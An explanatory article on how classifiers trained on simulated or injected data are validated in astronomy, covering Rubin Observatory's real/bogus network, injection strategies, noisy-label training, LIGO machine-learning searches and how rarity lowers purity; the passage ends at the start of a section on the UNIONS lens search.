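# Validating automated scientific discovery when training data comes from simulations

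## How sky surveys find rare events and why their classifiers learn from simulations

A sky survey photographs a large area of the sky in a planned pattern, usually many times. Comparing images of the same patch from different nights reveals stars that vary in brightness, asteroids that have moved, supernovae (exploding stars) and a few much rarer events. Modern surveys record far more changes than people can look at, so astronomers leave the first selection to machine-learning classifiers. These programs learn from labelled examples how to sort detections into classes. Real examples of rare events are scarce, so many classifiers learn partly or wholly from simulated ones.

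Anyone who relies on such a search needs to know how many real events it misses and how much of what it reports is false. The same questions now come up for AI research systems, which choose, run and report research steps with little human direction. Astronomy is a useful place to study these questions because astronomers can often measure the answers.

The largest optical survey now running is the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST), which the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began on 30 June 2026. It collects about a thousand images and 10 terabytes of data a night and will visit each point in the southern sky some 800 times over ten years, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). UW News is published by the University of Washington, whose researchers developed the observatory's alert software.

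### One detection, from exposure to spectrum

Suppose light from a supernova in a distant galaxy reaches Chile tonight. The Rubin Observatory's camera covers 9.6 square degrees in one exposure, nearly fifty times the area of the full moon, and delivers 8 gigabytes of raw data every 39 seconds, as Findeisen, Lim and colleagues report in *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (2026). The data go to a computing centre in California, where software subtracts a template, a reference image built from earlier exposures of the same area in the same colour filter. Whatever has stayed the same cancels out, and the supernova remains as a small bright spot in the difference image. The observatory aims to send an alert within two minutes of the exposure.

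The cancellation is never perfect. The air blurs every exposure by a different amount, so the software has to match the blur of the two images before subtracting one from the other. A poor match leaves a residue around bright stars, and a slight misalignment leaves a bright spot beside a dark one.

Next, the software searches the difference image for bright or dark spots that exceed five times the typical noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance of a fluctuation that large in one direction is about one in 3.5 million. But an image of 3.2 billion pixels has hundreds of millions of places where one could occur, so noise alone will produce on the order of a hundred detections per exposure, counting both bright and dark spots. A supernova too faint to pass the threshold never reaches a classifier.

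Artefacts are a bigger problem than noise. According to *Alert Production with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026), the observatory's draft account of its alert system, they may outnumber real sources among the raw detections by ten to one. Some come from cosmic rays striking the detector, and others from instrument effects that calibration failed to remove or from the subtraction itself. Simple filters discard detections on flagged pixels and streaks of implausible length. A real/bogus classifier, which separates real changes in the sky from artefacts, scores the rest. In *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026), Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues describe one built as a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns patterns directly from pixels. They kept it small so that it could run on ordinary processors within the time limit. It takes three cutouts of 51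 by 51 pixels centred on the detection (template, new image, difference) and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the detection more closely resembles the real sources in the training data.

Every detection that passes the quality filters becomes an alert, a data packet containing the new measurement, the three cutouts, the real/bogus score and any measurements of the same object from the previous twelve months. According to the draft, the score does not determine whether the alert is sent, so users of the stream have to choose their own minimum score.

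Alerts go first to brokers, software platforms that filter and classify them and pass them on to astronomers. Seven brokers receive the full stream directly, and their classification methods vary. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) uses two brokers: ALeRCE, which applies a model to the image cutouts and gives probabilities for five classes (active galactic nucleus, variable star, supernova, asteroid, bogus), and Lasair, which matches the alert's position against catalogues of known objects. *Identifying Transient Hosts in LSST's Deep Drilling Fields with Galaxy Catalogues* (Weston, Young and colleagues, 2025) sets out Lasair's matching rules. Lasair labels a detection a variable star if it coincides with a known one, an artefact if it is close to a catalogued bright star, a supernova if it is associated with a galaxy, and an "orphan" if nothing matches.

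A candidate is an alert that a classifier has accepted but nobody has confirmed. People or further software first vet it by inspecting the cutouts, the brightness over time and the likely host galaxy. If it passes, a second telescope takes its spectrum, which shows how bright it is at each wavelength. Astronomers define supernova types by their spectra, so they can then give a supernova a firm label.

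A search can miss an event at any stage. The event may be too faint or too close to the bright core of its galaxy, fall on a damaged pixel, get a low score from the classifier, or appear in a week when no spectrograph is free. A search's selection function is the probability that the search finds an event, given the event's properties.

### How many alerts Rubin issues

Findeisen and colleagues describe a system that will produce up to 10 million alerts a night, while the observatory's public announcements this year say up to seven million. According to the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), the higher figure is 10 to 20 times the output of current surveys such as the Zwicky Transient Facility in California, and one existing broker system, Kowalski, has a hard limit of about one million.

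Actual counts have been much lower. Rubin issued 800,000 alerts on 24 February 2026, the first night of the public stream, but that was a deliberate stress test. Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026) describes a week of hundreds of repeated observations of three fields chosen because they already had templates. At the end of June, Phil Marshall, deputy director of Rubin operations, cited "millions of alerts in just the last couple months" in the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026), an average of at most a few hundred thousand a night.

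One bottleneck is a shortage of templates, the earlier images that are subtracted from new ones. After a large expansion of template coverage on 21 May, Rubin Observatory's *Observations* listed templates for 1,444 square degrees in the best-covered filter and 25 in the worst, while the main survey covers 18,000. LSST:UK's June newsletter (2026) reported that the observing plan for the survey's early phase speeds up template production. Lost observing time is another bottleneck. A winter storm in July led to the evacuation of all staff, according to BioBioChile's *El sistema frontal impactó operaciones del Observatorio Vera C. Rubin* (2026), and a fault in the camera's cooling system kept the telescope idle from 15 to 26 November.

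Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) gives the latest count, 23,301 "good DIA sources" (detections in difference images) from 17 processed visits, nearly all from the night observing resumed after repairs. At that rate of about 1,370 per visit, a full night of a thousand visits would produce 1.4 million, but a single night with a late start is a poor basis for extrapolation. The observatory also does not define "good" or equate these detections with alerts sent. Of the week's 234 visits, 210 used the filter for which templates had been scarcest in May, which may be why the software processed so few.

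### Why real labels are scarce and skewed

Weston and colleagues expect LSST to discover orders of magnitude more transients (short-lived events) than will receive a spectrum. Astronomers can also estimate a supernova's type from how its brightness rises and fades, but these estimates are much less reliable, and a classifier trained on them would learn their errors.

Nor are the events that do get a spectrum a random draw. A spectrograph spreads an object's light over many wavelength bins, so it needs a brighter source than a camera does. Say it needs ten times the light. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so for a given kind of event the spectrograph reaches only $1/\sqrt{10}$ of the camera's distance, a little under a third. The volume of space within reach shrinks by the cube of that:

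$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\right)^3 \approx \frac{1}{32}$$

With these illustrative numbers, which ignore the expansion of the universe, every firm label comes from the nearest 3 percent of the volume in which the camera finds such events. Intrinsically dim kinds of explosion are also underrepresented among the labels, because the spectrograph can't classify them as far away as luminous ones. Telescope time is limited, and astronomers tend to pick events that look unusual or are easy to separate from their galaxy's light, which skews the sample further.

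More telescope time would ease some of this, but it would do little for a class of event that turns up a few times a decade. A new camera also starts with no labelled events of its own, just when its operators need a working classifier.

### Where training examples come from

In a full simulation, a computer generates everything in the image: the event, its galaxy, atmospheric blur, the effects of the telescope's optics and detector noise. The programmers know every label exactly and can produce as many examples as they like of any class they can model, including rarely observed ones. But the images contain only what the programmers thought to include.

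Injection means adding an artificial signal of known properties to real data. A supernova appears in an image as a point of light. To inject one, software measures how the telescope blurred the stars in a real exposure, scales a copy of that blurred point to the desired brightness and adds it to the pixels at a chosen position. The noise and artefacts around it are real. Comets and other extended or moving objects need a more elaborate model. Besides using injection for training, astronomers use it to test whether a finished search recovers the signals they planted.

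Real labelled events look right by definition, apart from the occasional wrong label. But they are scarce and skewed, as just described, and they become outdated when a change to a camera or its software means that old examples no longer look quite like new data.

Most projects combine these sources, and Rubin's real/bogus network is a typical case. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues first trained it on fully simulated survey images from the LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration, into which they injected extra point sources to raise the number of real examples to 89,066. They drew the same number of bogus examples at random from detections they had not injected. Once the commissioning camera had taken real images, they continued training on 183,046 sources that included injections into those images. Labelling that many cutouts by eye, at five seconds each, would take one person about 250 hours.

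### Measuring a classifier's errors

To turn real/bogus scores into decisions, somebody must set a decision threshold, accept every detection that scores above it and reject the rest. The counts below are invented, but they use the ratio of ten artefacts to one real source that Rubin's draft gives as possible for raw detections.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
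| Artefacts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,150 | 9,850 | 11,000 |

- **Completeness** is the fraction of real events that the search finds: 950 of 1,000, or 95 percent. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- **Purity**, also called precision, is the fraction of reported candidates that are real: 950 of 1,150, or 83 percent.
- **The false positive rate** is the fraction of non-events that the classifier wrongly accepts: 200 of 10,000, or 2 percent.
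- **Prevalence** is the fraction of all examined items that are real events of the kind sought: 1,000 of 11,000, or 9 percent.

The false positive rate is different from the share of candidates that are false, though the two are easy to confuse. In this example, the classifier accepts 200 of 10,000 artefacts, so its false positive rate is 2 percent. Those 200 artefacts make up 17 percent of the candidates, because the other candidates are only 950 real events.

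Papers often also report accuracy, the fraction of all decisions that are correct, which is 97.7 percent here. A classifier that rejected every detection would still reach 90.9 percent, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance when real events are in the minority.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting accepts only 800 of the real events and 20 of the artefacts. Purity rises to 98 percent and completeness falls to 80 percent. A team with a few hours of spectrograph time would prefer the higher purity, but a team looking for something that happens once in ten years would accept many artefacts to avoid missing it.

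To compare classifiers without committing to one threshold, researchers plot the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They lower the threshold from 1 to 0 and, at each step, plot completeness on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from the corner where the classifier accepts nothing to the corner where it accepts everything. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen artefact. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and random scores would give 0.5.

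Completeness is calculated from only the first row of the table, and the false positive rate from only the second. The ROC curve therefore stays the same whether artefacts outnumber real events by ten to one or by a million to one. Purity is calculated from both rows, so it depends on that ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

### How training data and the sky can differ

Researchers compute all of these measures on a test set of labeled examples that they kept out of training. The figures hold for real observations only to the extent that the test set resembles them. Domain shift is any change in the distribution of inputs or labels between training and use. One case is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between simulated training data and real observations.

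Sometimes the inputs change while the classes and their proportions stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, star images were typically 1.14 arcseconds wide in exposures from Rubin's commissioning camera in late 2024, but 0.78 arcseconds wide in those from its main camera in the last week of November 2026. A network trained only on the earlier images would now receive stars typically about a third narrower than those in its training data, and cosmic rays also appear as narrow spikes of light.

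Class proportions can change too, even if the images themselves look the same. The simulated training set for Rubin's network held equal numbers of real and bogus sources, but the raw detections may contain ten artefacts for every real source. A score that indicated even odds of a real source in training would then indicate much lower odds on the sky.

Finally, the sky may contain a class that the training data lacked. ALeRCE's five broad classes, for example, do not include kilonovae, the brief glows that follow mergers of two neutron stars. A classifier that divides its probability among a fixed list of classes will assign a kilonova to one or more wrong classes, possibly with high confidence. This is a problem for surveys meant to find new kinds of object, because the most interesting events are the least likely to have a class of their own.

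In practice these shifts occur together. A classifier trained on spectroscopically confirmed supernovae, then applied to everything the camera detects, will have to handle fainter images, a different mix of types, and probably some types for which no spectrum exists yet.

*Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026) identifies covariate shift and model misspecification as challenges for machine learning across the collaboration's work. A model is misspecified when no setting of the simulator reproduces the real data. Operators can correct a wrong value for atmospheric blur by measuring the blur and changing the setting. But if the simulator has no component for light scattered inside the telescope, for example, neither adjusting its existing settings nor using a larger training set will add the missing effect.

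## What simulated training data leave out

The training data for Rubin's first real/bogus network included no injected variable stars. Rubin's team later measured the effect of this omission by labelling thousands of real detections by hand and comparing the labels with the network's scores.

### Variable stars and Rubin's first classifier

Three convolutional layers, with 16, 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, detect local patterns in the cutouts, and two more layers combine the patterns into a score. On a test set from the commissioning camera, Acero-Cuellar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 98.06 percent, a purity of 97.87 percent and a completeness of 98.27 percent. These figures imply that about half the test set was real and that the network classified about 2 percent of the bogus examples as real.

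The scores are somewhat inflated because the developers also used the test set to choose which version of the network to keep. A bigger limitation is that the "real" sources in the test set were injected points of light, like those in the training set.

To check the network on real events, the team drew a random sample of about 16,000 detections. Over roughly three months, 35 volunteers with access to the commissioning data labelled more than 11,000 of them, looking at the same three cutouts that the network receives. About nine in ten were artefacts. The team also matched detections to asteroids and other solar system objects with known orbits, which gave 5,988 labels that did not depend on anyone's eye. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the network did as follows:

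| Kind of event | Detections | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system objects | 5,988 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Transients | 99 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| Variable stars | 316 | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The network accepted 84 of the 415 transients and variable stars combined, or 20 percent. A single completeness figure for this classifier therefore means little without the mix of events used to calculate it.

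Ninety-nine transients is a small sample. If the detections are independent, the standard error on the 73.7 percent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.737 \times 0.263}{99}} \approx 0.044$$

and a 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 64 to 81 percent. The test set's 98 percent lies far outside it. At that rate the network would have rejected about two of the 99 transients, and it rejected 26. The labels are a weaker point. Only one person looked at each detection, so there is no measure of how often the volunteers were wrong, and some of the 99 may be repeat detections of the same event, which would widen the interval. But to rescue the test score, about 25 of the 26 rejected transients would have to be artefacts with the wrong label.

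Acero-Cuellar and colleagues attribute the result for variable stars to the missing injections, which technical constraints had ruled out when they trained the model. An injected point source appears in the new image but not in the template. The same is true of an asteroid, because it was somewhere else when the telescope took the template exposures. A variable star appears in both images, so the difference image contains only its change in brightness. The training set did contain other examples with a star at the centre of both images, but these were residues of poor subtraction labelled "bogus". The network therefore probably learned to treat a star in the template as a sign of an artefact. This is consistent with its acceptance rates, which were 3.5 percent for variable stars and about 2 percent for bogus test examples.

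The team separately tested detection, the step before scoring. They injected points of light into new images before subtraction, some in galaxies and some at random positions, and counted how many the software detected. It found an average of 99 percent of sources brighter than six times the noise, and half of those at about 5.07 times the noise, just above its threshold of five. So for transients well above the noise, most of the loss came from the classifier. Like the training data, the test left out stars that were already in the template, because every injected source was a new point of light. It therefore doesn't measure completeness for those stars.

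### The model behind the 2026 alerts

On Rubin Observatory's community forum, kkruszynska asked in *Real/bogus classification for variable stars* about a score of 4 percent for variable stars mentioned in a 2025 workshop talk. According to the reply, the developers had expected poor performance, given the limits of the training set, and had several plans to improve it. The observatory's tutorial for data users, *306.4. Recalculate reliability scores*, advises caution with the scores of variable stars in particular.

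The main change since then is that later versions of the model are trained partly or wholly on real detections instead of injected ones, according to *DMTN 337*, a Rubin Observatory technical note that documents each version. Rubin Observatory now gathers labels from injections, its own staff and members of the public, who classify cutouts in Rubin Difference Detectives, a project on the citizen-science site Zooniverse. This should help with variable stars, because volunteers will see them in the same proportions as the telescope detects them. A full account of the model's architecture, training and performance was still in preparation in October, according to *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026).

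There is little outside evidence on the new scores. The developer of a competing classifier at the broker Lasair writes in Lasair's *r0b* that Rubin's score is very useful for first cuts but does not give a pure enough stream for transient astronomy. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* confirmed 32 pulsating stars of the RR Lyrae type among 40 candidates with at least 50 detections each in the alerts. The broker ALeRCE's classifier gave one of the confirmed stars an 81 percent probability of being bogus. The study can't show how well Rubin's own score works for such stars, because the observatory sends an alert whatever the score.

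The definition of a real detection also varies between surveys. *A GPU-Accelerated Transient Detection Pipeline for DECam Time-Domain Surveys* (2026) describes a classifier for the Dark Energy Camera in Chile whose training set included 137,232 recovered injections. Any detection that is not a subtraction artefact counts as real, including variable stars and minor planets. A team looking only for explosions would treat those variable stars as contamination.

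### Where to place injected sources

Rubin's developers placed their first injected sources at random positions. Most supernovae appear on galaxies, but few of these sources would have, because galaxies cover a small part of most images. *Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification* (Lee, Paek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this choice matters for the Korea Microlensing Telescope Network (KMTNet), which has three 1.6-metre telescopes in Chile, South Africa and Australia.

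The two training sets use the same six images. One has 3,000 sources injected at random positions in each image, 18,000 in all. The other has 19,203 injected sources, one for each galaxy that a catalogue lists in those fields. If the galaxy is visible, its source sits at a random position in a square around it that is scaled to the galaxy's size. If the galaxy is too faint to see, the source sits at its catalogued position. For both sets, the blur was measured separately in 16 regions of each image, because it varies across KMTNet's wide field.

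Then they trained convolutional networks on each set and on a combination of the two. They tested the networks on real images that KMTNet had taken during searches for the sources of two gravitational-wave events. The training data contained no real transients, and the test data kept their natural surplus of artefacts.

With random placement, the network found asteroids and rejected artefacts well but was weaker on transients near galaxies. Placement near galaxies fixed that weakness, but the network then tended to misclassify variable stars as transients, which raised its false positive rate. Training on the combined set gave a compromise between the two.

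The positions of the near-galaxy sources suggest why, since about 85 percent of them lay within 2.1 arcseconds of the galaxy's position, the typical width of a star in these images. Both a source that close and a variable star that has brightened look like extra light on top of something already in the template. KMTNet's team was looking for explosions, so accepting variable stars counted as an error, whereas at Rubin it was an error to reject them.

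Rubin's first network and the KMTNet network trained with random injections both did better on solar system objects than on transients. This similarity makes placement a plausible cause of the 26 lost transients, but doesn't prove it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their training images cover a limited range of observing conditions, so the size of the effect may differ on another telescope.

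### Real events inside the "bogus" class

Injection supplies examples of the "real" class without human labelling, but a classifier also needs bogus examples. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) avoid human labels for both classes. They label every recovered injection "transient" and every detection from the survey itself "bogus", knowing that some of the survey detections are real. The method depends on real events being a minority of the survey detections.

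The images came from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii. Nine in ten injected sources were assigned to a galaxy and placed at a distance from it that scaled with its size, and the rest were placed at random. The software detected 51,550 of the 89,570 injected sources and missed mostly faint ones. The survey supplied 43,607 detections for the bogus class.

To cope with the wrong labels, they adapted an existing technique called co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side. For each batch, each network computes a loss for every example, a number that is large when the network's score disagrees with the label. The network discards the examples with the largest losses and passes the rest to the other network, which learns from them. A real supernova labelled "bogus" looks like an injected source, so it tends to have a large loss and be discarded. The two networks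 start from different random weights, which makes each less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. Their version, asymmetric co-teaching, gives each class its own discard rate. For the original data, these rates were 5 percent for the survey detections and 1 percent for the injections, whose labels are more reliable.

To find out how much contamination the method tolerates, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues relabelled some injected sources as bogus, until these made up about 15, 25 or 35 percent of the bogus class. They measured accuracy on 4,820 detections of 306 objects that they had labelled by hand:

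| Added contamination | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Asymmetric co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| 35% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

Both forms of co-teaching hold up better than ordinary training. The asymmetric form has a clear advantage only at 35 percent contamination, and the plain form is slightly ahead at 15 and 25 percent. The experimenters based the discard rates on the contamination they had added, but an astronomer with a new survey would have to estimate it. The training set also shrank from 95,157 examples to 30,475 as contamination rose, because the experimenters removed survey detections to keep the classes balanced, so some of the decline in performance may come from having less data.

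A majority vote over all detections of an object, using the networks trained on the original data, gave the right label for 304 of the 306 objects. These were favourable cases because each object had clear detections on at least six nights.

This method would probably not have helped with Rubin's variable stars. Discarding examples with large losses removes mislabelled events that resemble the injections. A variable star labelled "bogus" resembles a subtraction artefact, so its loss is small and both networks keep learning from the wrong label. The evaluation could hardly have revealed this failure, because before labelling anything by hand, the team had filtered out objects that coincided with a point source in the template, which removes most variable stars.

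### Gravitational-wave searches in simulated and real noise

A classifier also has to recognise noise, and a simulation can omit kinds of noise as easily as kinds of event. Searches for gravitational waves isolate this problem well. Physicists can calculate the signal of two merging black holes from general relativity, so they can largely trust the training signals, but the noise is much harder to simulate.

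The two LIGO detectors, at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, record tiny changes in the lengths of their arms as a continuous series of numbers. Much of the noise is close to Gaussian, and a program can simulate it from its power at each frequency. But the detectors also produce glitches, which are short disturbances from instrumental or unknown causes, and some of these look like the brief signals of heavy black holes.

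The standard method, matched filtering, compares the data with a large bank of precomputed signals. It is the optimal linear filter if the noise is Gaussian and its properties stay constant. Real noise satisfies neither condition, so PyCBC, a widely used matched-filter search, guards against glitches by also testing whether a candidate has the shape of the predicted signal and whether its timing, amplitude and phase are consistent between the two detectors. PyCBC needed the equivalent of about 45 hours on a 16-core computer to search one month of data, while the fastest neural network needed one hour on a machine with a graphics processor.

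*MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a mock data challenge. Newer networks have since done better on the same test, but the results remain a clear comparison of simulated and real noise. Six groups submitted searches, four of them based on neural networks. The organisers ran each search on a month of noise with simulated signals added, and on the same noise without signals to count false alarms. They scored each search by its sensitive distance, the radius of a sphere with the same volume as the region of space in which the search finds mergers.

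Two of the four datasets used the same population of signals, one with simulated Gaussian noise and the other with real noise from LIGO's 2019 observing run. The table gives sensitive distances in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years) at a false-alarm rate of one per month.

| Search | Type | Gaussian noise | Real noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | Matched filter | 1,577 | 1,544 |
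| cWB | Looks for excess power | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| TPI FSU Jena | Neural network | 1,488 | 0 |
| Virgo-AUTh | Neural network | 1,241 | 1,092 |
| MFCNN | Neural network | 356 | 650 |
| CNN-Coinc | Neural network | 402 | 0 |

Schäfer and colleagues sum up the results as 95 percent of PyCBC's sensitive distance for the best network in Gaussian noise (on the easiest dataset; it was 94 percent on the one in the table) and 70 percent in real noise. Mergers fill a volume, so the shortfall in detections is larger than these percentages suggest:

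$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86 \qquad\qquad 0.70^3 \approx 0.34$$

If mergers were spread evenly through space, the best network would find about 86 percent as many as PyCBC in Gaussian noise, but about a third as many in real noise.

The two percentages belong to different networks, however, so the fall from 95 to 70 doesn't measure how real noise affected any single search. Jena's network was the best in Gaussian noise but found nothing in real noise, even allowing ten false alarms a month, because it ranked that many stretches of noise above every signal. Virgo-AUTh's network fell only from 79 percent of PyCBC's distance in Gaussian noise to 71 percent in real noise. Distances at one false alarm a month are also imprecise, since one or two noise events in the month set the threshold.

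All four neural networks had trained on real noise, so training on simulated noise does not explain their failures. Virgo-AUTh's network used a week of real noise, CNN-Coinc's used noise from Hanford alone, and the other two drew on the 81 days of real noise that the organisers supplied. The organisers also took the noise for the final test from those 81 days, so some networks may have trained on parts of the test noise. The failures therefore show how hard real noise is for a network, even one that has trained on samples of it.

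The test month contained 16,531 glitches at Hanford and 28,739 at Livingston, according to *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* (Nagarajan and Messenger, 2025). To keep to one false alarm a month, a network has to reject nearly all of them, including kinds that are rare or absent in its training sample. Schäfer and colleagues suspected that architecture also mattered, since Virgo-AUTh's 54-layer network may have been better able to represent glitches than Jena's simpler one.

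### Eleven learning biases

Nagarajan and Messenger then asked why networks had fallen short, and they describe 11 sources of bias. They call a network biased when it learns less from some signals than from others, although the data would allow it to learn more. Seven of the sources are in the training data, two are in the network and two are in how researchers evaluate it.

Several of them work against long signals. The duration of a signal depends mainly on the chirp mass, a combination of the two black holes' masses:

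$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{(m_1 m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}}$$

A signal's duration is proportional to $\mathcal{M}^{-5/3}$, so light pairs spend longer in the detectors' frequency range. If both masses are drawn evenly between 7 and 50 times the mass of the sun, as in the challenge's harder datasets, the longest signals last about 11 seconds, but only 4.6 percent of signals last more than 4 seconds and 0.22 percent more than 8. This seemingly neutral choice therefore gives the network very few long examples. Long signals are also harder to learn because the network has to connect features far apart in time. A network that reads one second at a time, like Jena's, receives only the end of them.

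Jena's results in the challenge are consistent with this. Its network favoured chirp masses between 20 and 35 solar masses, the range that contained about half of its training signals. It also missed most of the long signals, including many that PyCBC found with relatively high confidence.

Other biases concern the labels. At least a third of the signals in the real-noise test were so weak that they were practically indistinguishable from noise. If a training set has the same distribution, these weak examples train the network to classify noise as a signal. Training on more signals than noise samples also makes false alarms more likely, because the network can then reduce its training loss by classifying more samples of both kinds as signals.

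The variety of real noise is hard to capture in training data. A programmer can generate as many signals as desired, but recorded noise is finite, and glitch types don't shade smoothly into one another, so a network can't interpolate between the examples it has. It may give little weight to rare glitches and unusual noise levels, and fail on similar ones later. If the training noise is more orderly than real noise, the network's training scores will overstate how well it performs on real data. Networks also tend to learn slowly varying features before rapidly varying ones, and Nagarajan and Messenger think this may make it harder to tell a sharp glitch from the last moments of a merger.

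The remaining two biases come from the researchers. One is overlap between training and test data, such as the same glitch appearing in both. The other is an evaluation measure that gives some signals far more weight than others, which helps explain how a narrower search can look more sensitive than a broad one.

### How a narrower search can look more sensitive

A network that has failed to learn the long signals from light mergers is, in effect, a narrow search. It finds more heavy mergers at the same false-alarm rate because it has little sensitivity to light ones. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose that Gaussian noise gives a broad search a million independent chances a month to raise a false alarm, and a narrow search a hundred thousand. To allow one false alarm a month, the broad search then needs a threshold of 4.75 times the typical noise, and the narrow one only 4.26. A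 signal's strength is inversely proportional to its distance, so the narrow search can detect the signals it still covers 11 percent farther away, in a volume 38 percent larger.

The challenge's measure then rewards this exchange. It estimates the sensitive volume as

$$V \approx \frac{V_{\max}}{N}\sum_{\text{found}} \left(\frac{\mathcal{M}_i}{\mathcal{M}_{\max}}\right)^{5/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of injected signals and the sum runs over those the search found. The weights have a legitimate purpose. Light mergers are faint, so the organisers placed them closer to Earth to have enough detectable ones, and the weights correct for the smaller volume. But a merger of two black holes of 40 solar masses counts as much as 32 mergers of two black holes of 10 solar masses. A search could gain one of the former, lose 31 of the latter and come out with a greater sensitive distance.

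Researchers who look for the problem can also miss it because of the measure they use. Schäfer and colleagues estimated that short input windows reduced the networks' sensitivity by at most 1 percent, but their measure gives little weight to light mergers, which have long signals.

Nagarajan and Messenger had in mind AresGW, a later machine-learning search from one of the teams in the challenge. Its developers reported a greater sensitive distance than that of PyCBC, the standard method, in real noise at all false-alarm rates above one a month. But AresGW did not surpass PyCBC in the number of signals found.

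### Sage overtakes the standard search

Nagarajan and Messenger built a search called Sage to counter nearly all of these biases at once. They adjusted the mix of training signals to help the network with those it was slow to learn, and chose an architecture suited to long signals. On the challenge's real-noise test, at one false alarm a month, Sage found about 11.2 percent more signals than PyCBC had in 2022 and 48.29 percent more than AresGW. By those figures, AresGW had found about a quarter fewer signals than PyCBC at that rate.

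In the Sage experiments, networks trained on real detector noise separated signals from noise more confidently than networks trained on simulated Gaussian noise. Leaving glitches in the training data helped the network reject glitches it had not seen before. Training on a wider range of noise spectra also improved detection, even when some of those spectra lay outside the range of the test data. A larger network without Sage's design choices was far less sensitive than Sage.

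Sage's lead over PyCBC has some caveats. The 2022 entrants knew how the organisers would generate the test data but didn't see the data before submitting. By the time of Sage, the exact dataset was public, and Nagarajan and Messenger tuned their whole method to what they knew about it, although they trained on different simulated signals. PyCBC's developers tune it for false-alarm rates well below one a month, which it can estimate by shifting one detector's data in time against the other's. The masses in the test account for only about 1 percent of the signal bank in a full PyCBC search, by Schäfer and colleagues' count. Much of the rest is for lighter objects such as neutron stars, whose signals last far longer than any in the challenge.

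## Why near-perfect test scores can give mostly false candidates

The failures described so far came from differences between test data and real observations. Rarity is a separate problem, because a classifier can perform as well on the sky as on its test set and still produce a list of candidates that is almost entirely false. Even a small error rate, applied to millions of ordinary objects, yields more false candidates than there are real events. Searches for strong gravitational lenses face both problems, and one team published enough numbers to separate their effects.

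### Strong gravitational lenses

Mass bends light, so when a massive galaxy lies almost exactly in front of a more distant one, light from the distant galaxy reaches Earth by several routes. The distant galaxy then appears as multiple images, an arc or a complete ring around the nearer one. The ring's radius on the sky, called the Einstein radius, depends on the mass inside it, so astronomers use these gravitational lenses to measure the mass of galaxies, including their dark matter. They also use lenses to study how fast the universe expands.

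Few galaxies line up closely enough to produce strong lensing. A cautious estimate is that one galaxy in 10,000 shows recognisable lensing, and by early 2025 astronomers had confirmed fewer than 1,000 strong lenses. A neural network trained from scratch needs tens of thousands of examples, so almost all lens finders have learned from simulated lenses. The usual method is a form of injection, in which a program takes the image of a real galaxy, calculates how its mass would distort a second galaxy behind it, and adds the distorted image to the picture. The non-lens examples can be real images, because nearly every object in the sky is a non-lens.

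### From error rates to purity

Suppose a search examines $N$ objects and a fraction $\pi$ of them, the prevalence, are real events. With completeness $c$, the classifier accepts $c\,\pi N$ real events. With false positive rate $f$, it also accepts $f(1-\pi)N$ other objects. Purity is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

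This is Bayes' rule applied to a classifier. It is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{c}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The classifier determines only $c/f$, the factor by which acceptance raises the odds that an object is real. The odds before classification depend on how common the events are, and training can't change them.

Acevedo Barroso, Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for strong lensing by late-type galaxies in UNIONS*, give an example in which 1 galaxy in 10,000 is a lens. A hypothetical network finds every lens and correctly rejects 99 percent of everything else. Given ten million galaxies, it accepts all 1,000 lenses along with 1 percent of the 9,999,000 non-lenses, which is 99,990 objects. Only 1,000 of the 100,990 accepted objects are lenses, a purity of just under 1 percent. For half the accepted objects to be lenses,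 the network could accept no more than about one non-lens in 10,000.

The next table applies the formula to a better classifier, with a completeness of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.26 percent.

| Prevalence | Purity |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1.2% |

Developers usually test on balanced sets, as in the first row, because these need the fewest images. Purity measured on a balanced set is almost useless for judging a search for rare objects until someone recalculates it for the real prevalence.

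### The UNIONS search

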